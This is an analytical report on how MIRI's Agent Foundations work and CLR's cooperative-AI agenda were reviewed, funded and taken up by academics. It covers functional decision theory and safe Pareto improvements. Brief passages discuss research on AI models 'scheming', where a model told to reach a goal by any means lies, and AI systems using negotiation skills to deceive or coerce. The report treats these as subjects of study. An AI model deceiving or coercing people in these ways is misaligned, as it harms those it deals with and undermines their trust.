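An agent here is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers in MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, asked how an ideal agent would reason and decide, at first ignoring how much computing power it would need. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described this as trying to design a safe AI system with, for example, a computer the size of Jupiter. Any problem that remains with that much computing power must come from a gap in human understanding, not from slow hardware.

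Most of the work that MIRI later submitted for review concerned logical uncertainty. For example, the definition of pi settles whether the digit in position 10^100 is a 7, so the usual rules of probability allow only a probability of 0 or 1. Yet someone who can't do the calculation would sensibly say one in ten. MIRI wanted rules for assigning such probabilities consistently, for instance so that the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to one.

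Another topic was how a program could reason about programs like itself. For example, a program might have to prove that a new version of itself is safe before switching to it. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply prove that a successor using the same rules reasons soundly. One partial solution is to give the program a limited number of levels of trust. A program with five levels can approve a successor with four, which can approve one with three, and so on.

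Soares used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for it, and because he doubted that people could make a very powerful system safe without understanding in principle how it reasoned. He did not expect real AI systems to work by proving theorems.

### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy found MIRI especially hard to evaluate, partly because the institute's work often fell outside any academic subfield. The funder therefore organised its own review in 2016. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request, since a grant would pay for more people like them.

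Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student to judge MIRI's work much as a journal would. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reprints the plan. The academics were to assess the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for understanding reasoning, but not whether the results made AI safer. Open Philanthropy put that question to four technical advisers who knew the debate about AI risk: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

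Before the reviews began, Soares wrote down how likely he thought the academics were to find each paper good, bad or "meh":

| Subject of the paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that reason about their successors | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |
| Probabilities for mathematical statements | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither academic was impressed |
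| Prediction when answers arrive late | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both academics were critical |
| Approximate answers to hard calculations | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

He was right that most reviewers would be unmoved, though they liked one of the papers he had least hope for. The full reports on three of the papers are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The academic who reviewed Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on successors estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and noticed that they had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program.

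One reviewer of the paper on mathematical probabilities objected that its algorithm was hopelessly slow. Its running time was doubly exponential, meaning it grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2^n. That is about 4 billion steps when n is 5, and more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe when n is 10. Soares accepted the mathematics but replied that he wasn't looking for a practical algorithm. Nobody could compute the existing ideal methods even in principle, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", and that was progress.

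Reviewers also found ordinary mistakes. Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the paper on late answers incorrect. One academic found several gaps in its main proof and concluded that the result could not be relied on as it stood but could probably be repaired. Jessica Taylor, a co-author, then published clarifications. The reviewer also complained that MIRI had reinvented an existing framework with unclear notation. Soares agreed about the notation but said that MIRI's problem differed from the standard one in important ways.

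Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the paper on successors. After talking to its advisers, it compared the whole output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. This may be a little unfair to MIRI. Soares thought another recent paper, on game theory, would have impressed academics more, but it was not among those reviewed. The academics also did not see the fifth result, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

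The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was unlikely to help if AI that transforms society arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others. He might also have shared more of MIRI's assumptions. A funder cannot easily tell these explanations apart.

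The reviews did not persuade Soares to give up the agenda. He traced the disagreement to two beliefs that a referee can't settle by checking a proof about logic. The first was that advanced AI would be very hard to make safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. The second was that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first.

### Why the grant grew

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite "strong reservations" about its research. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but rejected that option because of the reviews. Still, it did not treat the reviews as decisive. Its staff thought the work might have been misjudged, and they wanted some people in the field to take a different approach from everyone else. They also credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of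 making AI systems pursue what people actually value. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

MIRI (2016) announced that the grant was still its largest to date. An academic grant panel with the same reports would probably have given nothing, because it would have had no reason to reward MIRI for anything except the proposed research.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), the next grant was much larger. The funder promised $3.75 million over three years and now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of "logical induction", the result that MIRI had kept confidential in 2016. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and it combined the strengths of two of the earlier papers. The reviewer was a machine learning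 researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding, and who was also interested in AI safety. The funder had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

One enthusiastic review is fairly weak evidence if the funder had to search for it. If each expert has a 10% chance of loving a paper, a funder that asks ten of them has about a 65% chance of finding at least one who does. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction. But logical induction was newer and, by Soares's own account, much more interesting than the papers the academics had read. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but the case that the research had some real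 chance of proving extremely valuable had grown stronger. Such a chance can be enough to justify a grant from a funder that makes many risky ones.

### Functional decision theory and its referees

MIRI also looked for academic readers itself. MIRI says its staff revised several technical reports for conferences and workshops, and they took one idea, functional decision theory, to philosophers.

The theory is easiest to understand through a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A player sees a clear box with $1,000 in it and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the player to take both.

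Followers of causal decision theory choose by what their action will cause. The money is already in place, so they take both boxes and get $1,000 more than they would from the closed box alone, whatever it holds. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take both boxes receive $11,000 on average, while people who take only the closed box receive $990,000.

Followers of evidential decision theory choose the action that would be the best news, so they take only the closed box. The theory has trouble with a different case, in which smoking is harmless but some people are born with a brain lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. A person following the theory should refuse a cigarette because accepting one would be a sign of the lesion, even though refusing does nothing to remove it.

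In all three theories, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The theories differ in which probability the agent uses. In the evidential theory it is the probability of the outcome given that the agent acts in a certain way, and in the causal theory it is the probability the outcome would have if the agent were to act that way. In functional decision theory, the agent treats their way of deciding as a mathematical function and asks how probable the outcome would be if that function produced a certain answer. MIRI compares this to predicting someone's answer to a sum by doing the same sum. Newcomb's predictor is in effect computing the player's function, so the player should take one box. Whether the smoker has the lesion does not depend on the function, so the smoker may as well smoke.

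Soares developed the idea in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher. In the version for a philosophy workshop, they wrote that both rival theories faced "fatal counterexamples" (Soares and Levinstein, 2017). *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted a revised version in 2019 and published it the next year, with only "counterexamples" in the abstract (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). Many philosophers defend one of the older theories and would dispute the word "fatal", but it is not known whether a referee asked for the change.

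Yudkowsky and Soares were less successful with another paper on the theory. One referee, the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, recommended that they resubmit it after major revisions. They had already revised it once, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz then took the unusual step of publishing much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

Schwarz thinks functional decision theory gives terrible advice. In one example, a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. A follower of the theory refuses, because people known to refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this man is already being blackmailed, so it is too late for that benefit. But Schwarz says he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads, and that this disagreement was not his reason for withholding approval.

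As a referee, he raised more mundane objections. He said Yudkowsky and Soares had switched between definitions of their theory and had not mentioned similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. They also kept claiming that followers of their theory do better, without offering a neutral way to measure this. For example, a person who never pays blackmailers may do better over a lifetime but much worse when someone does blackmail them.

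Schwarz also raised a problem that the authors had admitted was unsolved. If an agent's function produces "one box", then supposing that it produces "two boxes" is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement of this kind, so the agent could conclude both that the closed box would be empty and that it would be full.

He denied that being outside academia had counted against the authors, and thought they could probably have published the paper after a few more rounds of revision. Leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. An academic co-author could have helped with the faults he listed, and the paper with Levinstein was accepted. But the two papers probably had different referees, so the comparison is weak evidence that a co-author helps.

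Many of the replies appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with Yudkowsky's readers, in the thread *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. Some commenters called the blackmail case impossible, since no blackmailer would approach someone certain to refuse. Others pointed out that real blackmailers make mistakes, and that Schwarz had assumed a fallible one. A commenter called dxu offered a subtler defence, arguing that people who seem to face blackmail can't be sure whether they are the real victim or the one imagined in the blackmailer's prediction. By refusing, the imagined victim protects the real one. Another commenter answered that the paper should have argued for this view if the theory depended on it. In May 2020 a reader brought dxu's defence to Schwarz's own blog. Schwarz replied within hours that he saw what dxu probably meant, but could find no argument for it.

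At Carl Shulman's suggestion, the philosopher William MacAskill also tried to bridge the gap between the institute and academia in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He was mostly negative about the theory, but described writing about it at all as a sign of respect.

The most useful response for MIRI came from Kocurek, an academic who rejects functional decision theory in favour of causal decision theory. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* argues that functional decision theory can still survive Schwarz's problem about impossible suppositions. Most people don't know exactly which function describes their decisions, but they can suppose that their way of deciding, whatever it is, leads them to take one box. This supposition is possible because they might have had a different way of deciding. Schwarz had suggested something similar. An AI system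 that can read its own code may not be able to use this solution. For such cases, Kocurek turns to existing philosophical work on reasoning from impossible assumptions, and leaves open which version is best.

Academic attention therefore clarified the theory and connected it to earlier work, though it did not persuade these critics. Kocurek took up the problem because other philosophers had published on it, so MIRI could hardly have bought such help with a grant.

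### Private by default

In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private unless its staff saw a specific reason to release it. He worried that some results could help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He also wanted MIRI's researchers to follow their ideas without constantly asking whether each was safe to publish, and to spend less time explaining their work to outsiders.

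Under this policy, MIRI had to find colleagues mainly through personal contact. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said that most of his technical work was "nondisclosed-by-default". He also taught at workshops, interviewed engineers and managed grants for people who wanted to retrain in machine learning. Such methods can work for hiring engineers but are less attractive to doctoral students and young professors, who need publications to get their next job.

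Logical induction shows that an organisation can also lose funding through secrecy. While the result was confidential, no outside academic reviewed it, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a third of what it had considered giving for that year. After an expert read it, Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support. Secrecy is reasonable if a result is dangerous, but outsiders who can't see the result can't tell whether it is dangerous or just weak.

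### Publishing outside academic venues

Most AI safety groups publish their work, though often on their own websites, on LessWrong or as preprints, which are papers released before peer review. The usual defence is that this is faster. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AI to match human abilities within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing.

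Waiting for a conference slows research less than one might expect, because researchers can post a preprint and carry on working while referees read it. Academics in machine learning already do this. Adam Gleave, founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference takes place. Researchers mainly lose the time they spend writing for strangers and answering their objections, but much of the benefit of review comes from that work.

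Yudkowsky made a better argument against academic review in an email that Open Philanthropy saw before the 2016 reviews. He expected the ideas that would eventually make AI safe to be very simple at heart, so that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." Academics reward difficult results, and might steer researchers towards impressive but useless mathematics. This is a real danger, and Open Philanthropy did ask its academic reviewers how hard the results were to obtain. But it asked its advisers whether the work would reduce the risk, and most of them were doubtful too.

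David Krueger, whose 2023 post on LessWrong listed AI safety researchers' reasons for avoiding academic venues, has also written on the forum about harm to their reputation. He wrote that some claims made there lead some established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and feel very sure. Insularity is also hard to give up because it saves effort. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is much easier than vetting "a random person from the internet". However, the people he already knows are likely to have read the same things he has.

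Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers working on mechanistic interpretability have missed or rebuilt things the specialists already knew. Schwarz made the same complaint about decision theory, and a reviewer made it about MIRI's work on prediction. Reviewers would catch more of these problems if the newcomers published in academic venues. But joining a university would not stop researchers from following fashions, as Saphra and Wiegreffe's joke about free pizza suggests.

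The most serious charge is that a close community may misread its own evidence. In the 1970s several teams taught sign language to apes, and some reported that the animals were forming sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers. In 2025 the team quoted in Transformer compared work on AI "scheming" to this ape research. A model's behaviour can be as ambiguous as an ape's. If researchers tell a model to reach a goal by any means and it lies, it may have a hidden aim, or it may simply be following instructions. To find out, they could remove the instruction and run the test again.

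Safety researchers can reply that academics have biases as well. Most academics dismissed the subject for years, and a sceptical referee may explain away a real warning as easily as a worried author can imagine one. AI models are also much easier to retest than chimpanzees, so a critic with access to the model can check a claim in days without waiting for a journal. "Lessons from a Chimp" accepts that scheming could be dangerous and calls for more careful experiments for that reason. A control test takes little time, even by the standards of someone who expects powerful AI within two years.

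Researchers can also get outside criticism without submitting to a journal. In 2016 Open Philanthropy chose reviewers for MIRI's research, published most of their reports and let Soares answer them in public, and a flawed proof was fixed. Few small organisations could arrange this for every paper, because it took a large funder, a dozen reviewers and several times as much of MIRI's staff time as a charity evaluation normally requires.

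## From a suffering-focused charity to university research on cooperative AI

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London, aims to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a very large scale in the future. This concern was as unfamiliar to most academics as MIRI's questions, but while MIRI asked academics to judge its answers, CLR helped to found a field in which professors could work without sharing its concern. In 2021 a donor acting partly on CLR's advice committed $18 million to research on cooperation involving AI systems, and most of the grants since then have gone to university researchers.

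### From suffering to failed bargains

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had about 14 full-time staff at the end of 2021, according to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. Its main worry was conflict. For example, an AI system might threaten to do something terrible unless a rival gave in, then carry out the threat if the rival refused.

Jesse Clifton, a researcher at CLR, turned this worry into a research programme for several disciplines in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He started from a puzzle in political science about why two rational states would fight a costly war when both should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. James Fearon's standard explanations are that they can't trust each other to keep a settlement, that each has private information and a reason to lie about it, or that they can't divide what they want.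 Clifton expected advanced AI to change these conditions, because AI systems might be able to rewrite their own goals, predict each other very well or prove that they will keep a promise.

One of his examples, based on work by Robert Powell, concerns a territory that two countries can't divide. Suppose that the territory is worth 100 to each country, that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and that each side would lose 20 by fighting. War then gives them 40 and 20 on average. If they both trust a computer simulation of the war and accept its result, they avoid the war and get 60 and 40 on average. But they have to agree on the odds first, and rivals often disagree about them.

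The agenda was accessible to academics. Clifton listed the relevant disciplines under each section, from international relations to formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief). In the introduction, he wrote of "potentially-catastrophic inefficiencies" instead of suffering. An economist could accept that phrase without holding any view about the distant future.

CLR had another reason to write this way. In about 2019 it had worked with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy on guidelines for discussing very high stakes. The guidelines for people focused on s-risks advised them to be nuanced about pessimistic views of the future and to concentrate on practical questions where possible. It is unclear how much the guidelines affected Clifton's wording, but CLR was already trying to make its concerns easier for others to hear.

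### The donor and the foundation

For 2021, CLR planned to "build a field around bargaining in artificial learners". It also began to advise the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that is now Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. Partly on CLR's recommendation, Macroscopic committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation, gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a new laboratory, and invested in Anthropic.

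CLR recommended the foundation, and three of its staff formed the team that set it up. Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had just been a summer fellow at CLR, joined them and later became the foundation's research director.

CLR was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but admitted that it had mostly investigated opportunities it heard about through people it already knew. It also depended on Macroscopic, the donor it was advising. In December 2021 CLR had 2.07 million Swiss francs, enough for 8.8 months of planned spending, and warned that it might face serious difficulties without Macroscopic's continued support. This gave CLR a reason to recommend what Macroscopic already liked, although in this case the recommendation matched a plan that CLR had made for itself.

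The foundation announced itself in May 2021 through a commentary in *Nature*. An early version of its website listed five prospective trustees: Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Ruairi Donnelly, who chaired CLR's board. By 2025 the board consisted of Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, and Clifton, who by then worked for Macroscopic. People from CLR had one of the five seats on the proposed board and one of the six on the later one, so they could not by themselves control the organisation they had helped to create.

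The foundation's mission was correspondingly broad. In its statement about the gift, Macroscopic spoke of improving the quality of life of future generations, and the foundation promised to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all. A researcher could support these aims without prioritising s-risks over other problems, or even having heard of them.

The foundation still didn't want to fund research just because academics found it interesting. It explained that a result could be important within a discipline but do little to make AI systems more cooperative. Like Coefficient Giving, it also preferred neglected problems to those that several research groups were already competing to solve.

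### Conitzer's laboratory

The foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The donor, Macroscopic, gave the lab another $3 million directly, for a total of $3.5 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*.

Conitzer's interests were close to those of the funders. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, he wrote that designers could make AI agents fundamentally unlike human strategists, which might avoid tragedies in new ways. He added that the drawback for researchers was that many of their intuitions about games, decisions and even beliefs would begin to fail. That difficulty also makes the subject attractive to theorists. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2024) sets out a research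 agenda on the game theory of highly advanced agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation.

The two sides can still value the same paper for different reasons. A computer scientist wants to know how hard it is to find a cooperative solution in an arbitrary game, and would consider a proof that no efficient method is likely to exist a good result. CLR wants to know whether two powerful AI systems in a dispute would use such a solution. They might use one in the few cases that matter even if the general problem is intractable, or fail to use one even if the problem is easy.

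### The other academics

By December 2024 the foundation had listed 12 grants, worth about $3.1 million altogether. The recipients included game theorists, psychologists and machine learning researchers, as a selection from the foundation's list shows:

| Researchers | University | Grant | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge whether one agent helped another |
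| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Negotiation and deception by language models |
| Ariel Procaccia | Harvard | $233,264 | How an AI system can act for a whole group of people |
| Wolfram Barfuss | Bonn | €172,000 | When learning agents cooperate without being designed to |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | $123,682 | What it means for agents to share an intention |
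| Akbir Khan | University College London | £10,000 | How agents can influence what their opponents learn |

The foundation also paid for a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which AI agents had to cooperate with partners they had never encountered. It attracted 672 entries from 117 teams for a prize pool of $10,000. Academics and students will do a lot of work for a public ranking, so a contest can involve more teams than most charities could hire.

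The academics also influence the foundation. Conitzer, Jaques and Jakob Foerster of Oxford have all advised it and received grants from it. In a young field, the best-informed advisers are often also the strongest applicants, but the arrangement gives established grantees a say in which problems seem important.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The best-known joint result came from an idea Caspar Oesterheld had in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces its history. Suppose the owner of an AI system expects other AI systems to threaten that system. The owner could give it an extra goal that hardly matters to anyone, such as preventing the construction of a certain statue, and make it respond to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats against its original goals. A blackmailer would then do just as well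 by threatening to build the statue. If negotiation failed and the blackmailer carried out the threat, the result would be an unwanted statue instead of a catastrophe. Tobias Baumann called this a surrogate goal in a 2017 blog post.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gave a more general and exact version. A Pareto improvement makes nobody worse off and usually makes somebody better off. The paper's improvements are safe because this holds however the negotiators would have behaved, so nobody has to predict the outcome.

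In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints an expert commission to decide whether to demand it. If one country demands the desert and the other gives way, the first gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they get 1 each. If both send an army to demand it, they fight a devastating war and get −3 each. Either country could also come without an army, but if the other is armed, the unarmed country gets −5 and the armed one gets 5, so by default both arm.

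The countries can do better by giving their commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army. If they both demand the desert, the countries settle the matter peacefully and get 1 each, but the commissions must treat this clash as if it were worth −3. Each country could, for instance, pay its commission according to the old numbers. Since the commissions face the same choices with the same rewards as before, they should make the same demands:

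| Decision by the commissions | Old result (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the first row changes, and its outcome improves for both countries. Neither country needs to know how likely that row is. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, there would be a war in one case out of 16, and each country would get 0.75 on average, compared with 1 under the new instructions.

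The false value of −3 is essential because, if the commissions knew that a clash was really worth 1, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did. Both would always demand it and get 1. Aliceland would then be worse off if its commission would otherwise have won the desert and a payoff of 2, so Aliceland could reasonably refuse.

Each instruction must also be public, binding and conditional on the other country giving the same one. Otherwise Bobbesia could wait until Aliceland had disarmed and then send its army. People find such commitments hard to make, and a human commission might not fear a make-believe war as much as a real one. The idea suits AI systems better if their designers can fix their goals and let others inspect those goals.

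Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the rewards. These assumptions are modest for ideal reasoners. Under them, deciding whether a game has a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

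There may also be several safe improvements to choose from. If another unarmed option let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully whenever both sides demanded it, Aliceland would prefer that version and Bobbesia the original. The countries would then have to bargain over which version to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country can accept whichever version the other side proposes, since it will usually still gain from avoiding war. This is good advice for a country that mainly fears war, but it gives the other country a reason to insist on the version it prefers.

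Later research has partly addressed how often such improvements exist. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players pay each other. In one version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other, both players get −9 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. With payments and joint commitments, the players can change the crash result to −2 each and raise the swerving player's result to 3, with the other still getting 5, while keeping the structure of the game. In tests on randomly generated games, their methods, especially payments, made safe improvements substantially larger and more common than earlier methods did.

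### The idea returns to CLR

CLR's own researchers continued to develop the theory. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied "renegotiation", in which each side keeps its original demands but adds a clause proposing a less destructive outcome if those demands clash. For example, one AI system may demand half of a resource, while another demands 80% and will use a doomsday device if refused. With a renegotiation clause, they would make the same demands and still fail to agree, but would then struggle over the resource without the device.

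The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes promoting safe Pareto improvements as one of CLR's two main agendas by 2025. Its staff had begun to draft policies that AI companies could adopt to make their systems more likely to use the method. In its agenda for 2026, CLR planned to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would later rule out the method. Oesterheld and Nathaniel Sauerberg, his co-author on the 2026 paper, commented on a draft. The idea began as unpublished work at the charity, and it had definitions, proofs and academic critics before the charity tried to put it into practice.

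CLR's new agenda also contains serious objections. An AI system that expects a failed negotiation to be harmless may demand more, just as people with fire insurance may be more careless with matches. Its opponent would foresee this and refuse to take part. One solution is for each side to show that it makes the same demands as it would if the other had refused. But outsiders would have to verify how an AI system would have behaved in a situation that never arose, which could be very hard.

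Developers might also rule out the method by accident. CLR gives the example of a company that sensibly forbids its AI system to change its own goals without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. CLR concedes that advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements anyway, but it works on them because it isn't confident enough of this and thinks the stakes are enormous.

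The academics and the charity's researchers wrote other papers together. Stastny, Riché and colleagues, who came from CLR, three universities and DeepMind, wrote *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* about what happens when AI systems have different ideas of a fair agreement. Two NeurIPS workshops accepted the paper. Oesterheld also wrote "The Evidentialist's Wager" with Oxford philosophers, including William MacAskill of the Global Priorities Institute. The paper is about people who are unsure whether to follow causal or evidential decision theory, rival theories that give different answers to Newcomb's problem. In a very large universe, many others may reason as these people do, so under the evidential theory their choice is evidence of what all those others will choose, and far more is at stake. They may therefore have reason to follow the evidential theory even if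 they think it is probably wrong. CLR was interested in the same question because it bears on whether distant agents who can never meet might cooperate.

### When cooperative skills do harm

General research on cooperation would serve CLR's aim only if it helped AI systems avoid disasters more than cause them. At a March 2022 seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series, Clifton and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student whom CLR had supported, argued that this would not happen automatically.

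An AI system that understands what another party wants can suggest a deal that suits them both, or work out which lie the other will believe. Similarly, the ability to make binding commitments lets an AI system guarantee a peace agreement, but also guarantee that it will carry out a threat. CLR describes two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing what the other has done. If they had been less able to commit themselves, one could still have backed down.

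Clifton and Martin therefore wanted the foundation to pursue "differential progress", favouring skills that reliably make people better off over skills that are just as useful for deception or coercion. They thought researchers first needed rigorous definitions and measurements of cooperative intelligence, and presented some early work on these.

Measuring cooperation is difficult. Suppose two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. A considerate negotiator and a bully might both reach an agreement every time, so a test that counts agreements would give them the same score. The bully's weakness might appear only against another bully, when neither gives way and both get nothing. A useful test would need many kinds of opponent, including some that nobody has built yet.

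The foundation adopted differential progress as a policy. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper that inspired the foundation, had already noted that research on cooperation might make coercion more effective and that cooperation can harm outsiders. For instance, two shops' pricing systems may learn to cooperate by charging customers more.

*Cooperative AI*, an EA Forum post about things that confuse newcomers to the field, responds to this worry. It accepts that the same abilities are useful for deception, manipulation and extortion, but points out that people outside the field are developing them anyway. Cooperative AI researchers can study these abilities as they emerge and try to steer them. This is a good reason for the field to exist, but a weaker defence of any particular project, because a new training method could still make AI systems better at extortion sooner than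 otherwise.

The foundation also cannot avoid every dangerous skill, because some are useful too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of its online course, gives the example of punishment. An AI system that can punish others can bully them, but social norms collapse if nobody can punish cheats. The course also describes good and bad uses of "opponent shaping", which means acting in ways that change what opponents learn. This might teach them that cooperation benefits them, or that they should submit. Khan's £10,000 grant was for research on opponent shaping.

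The foundation has also invited proposals on how far differential progress is possible. It deserves credit for funding research that could undermine its strategy, but the invitation means its donors can't yet be confident that the strategy works.

### Mission drift or a broader mission

The foundation never promised to concentrate on suffering, so it hasn't drifted from its stated goal. CLR's researchers had deliberately broadened the focus earlier, when they described their concern as a problem of failed cooperation and then helped to create an organisation with that broader purpose. CLR later told donors in its *2023 Fundraiser* (2023) that its work on conflict was also valuable to people with other reasons to worry about a world with many powerful AI systems.

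Still, only part of the benefit went towards CLR's aim. None of the foundation's summaries of its first 12 grants mentions extreme suffering, and some of the projects are only distantly related to the conflicts CLR feared. Barfuss's project uses games that researchers also apply to climate change. It may reveal something general about how groups of learning agents come to cooperate, but it would be hard to show that it makes an AI system less likely to carry out a terrible threat.

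A later list of five grants, from July 2025, is closer to CLR's concerns. One grant supports Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, who is developing ways to measure AI systems' ability to coerce others. Another went to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to study how interactions between AI agents could endanger international security. The foundation also gave CLR £74,344 to investigate how AI systems acquire goals such as spite. Clifton had led CLR until January 2025 and sat on the foundation's board, so the foundation needed to take particular care over conflicts of interest with this grant.

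Better bargaining may not solve the problem of spite. Aliceland and Bobbesia can agree to avoid a war because neither wants one. But if Bobbesia enjoyed Aliceland's suffering, a peaceful settlement might make it worse off, and the improvement would no longer be safe. CLR's other main agenda in 2025 concerned the "personas" that AI models adopt, including malicious ones, which it considered especially worrying for s-risks. A charity that relied on the wider field to cover its concerns would probably have neglected this subject.

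CLR has little independent evidence about whether its strategy reduces s-risks. At the end of 2021 it admitted that its best ideas for reducing them were either indirect, such as further research, or not yet reliable enough to use. It also lacked systematic evaluation of its research, especially by outsiders, and said its unusual priorities made this difficult to arrange.

### What the grantees studied before

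Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published papers in 2005 on eliminating inferior strategies from games and in 2006 on calculating the best strategy to commit to, both subjects central to safe Pareto improvements. The National Science Foundation, an American government agency, funded the first paper on those improvements, which also appeared before the laboratory existed. Macroscopic therefore seems to have used its $3 million more to back a researcher already interested in this area than to change what he studied.

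CLR influenced Conitzer's work more clearly through Oesterheld, who had developed the question at the charity before bringing it to a university. In 2021, CLR's fund gave Oesterheld a scholarship for graduate study in computer science. Emery Cooper also moved from CLR to Conitzer's laboratory, and in 2026 she was still helping to choose which projects CLR's fund supported. A professor with a grant to consider a new topic can also benefit from a colleague who has thought about it for years and can explain why it is interesting.

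Christian Schroeder de Witt's case is more ambiguous. When the foundation announced funding for him to join Foerster's laboratory at Oxford, it said he worked mainly on systems of several learning agents and on the interaction between people and AI. He was also leading work that applied computer models to climate policy. He and six others on the foundation's grants list, including Conitzer, Foerster and Barfuss, later contributed to its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025). This suggests the grantees took an interest in the foundation's concerns, but the report has more than 40 authors, and contributing to it takes much less commitment than changing a research programme.

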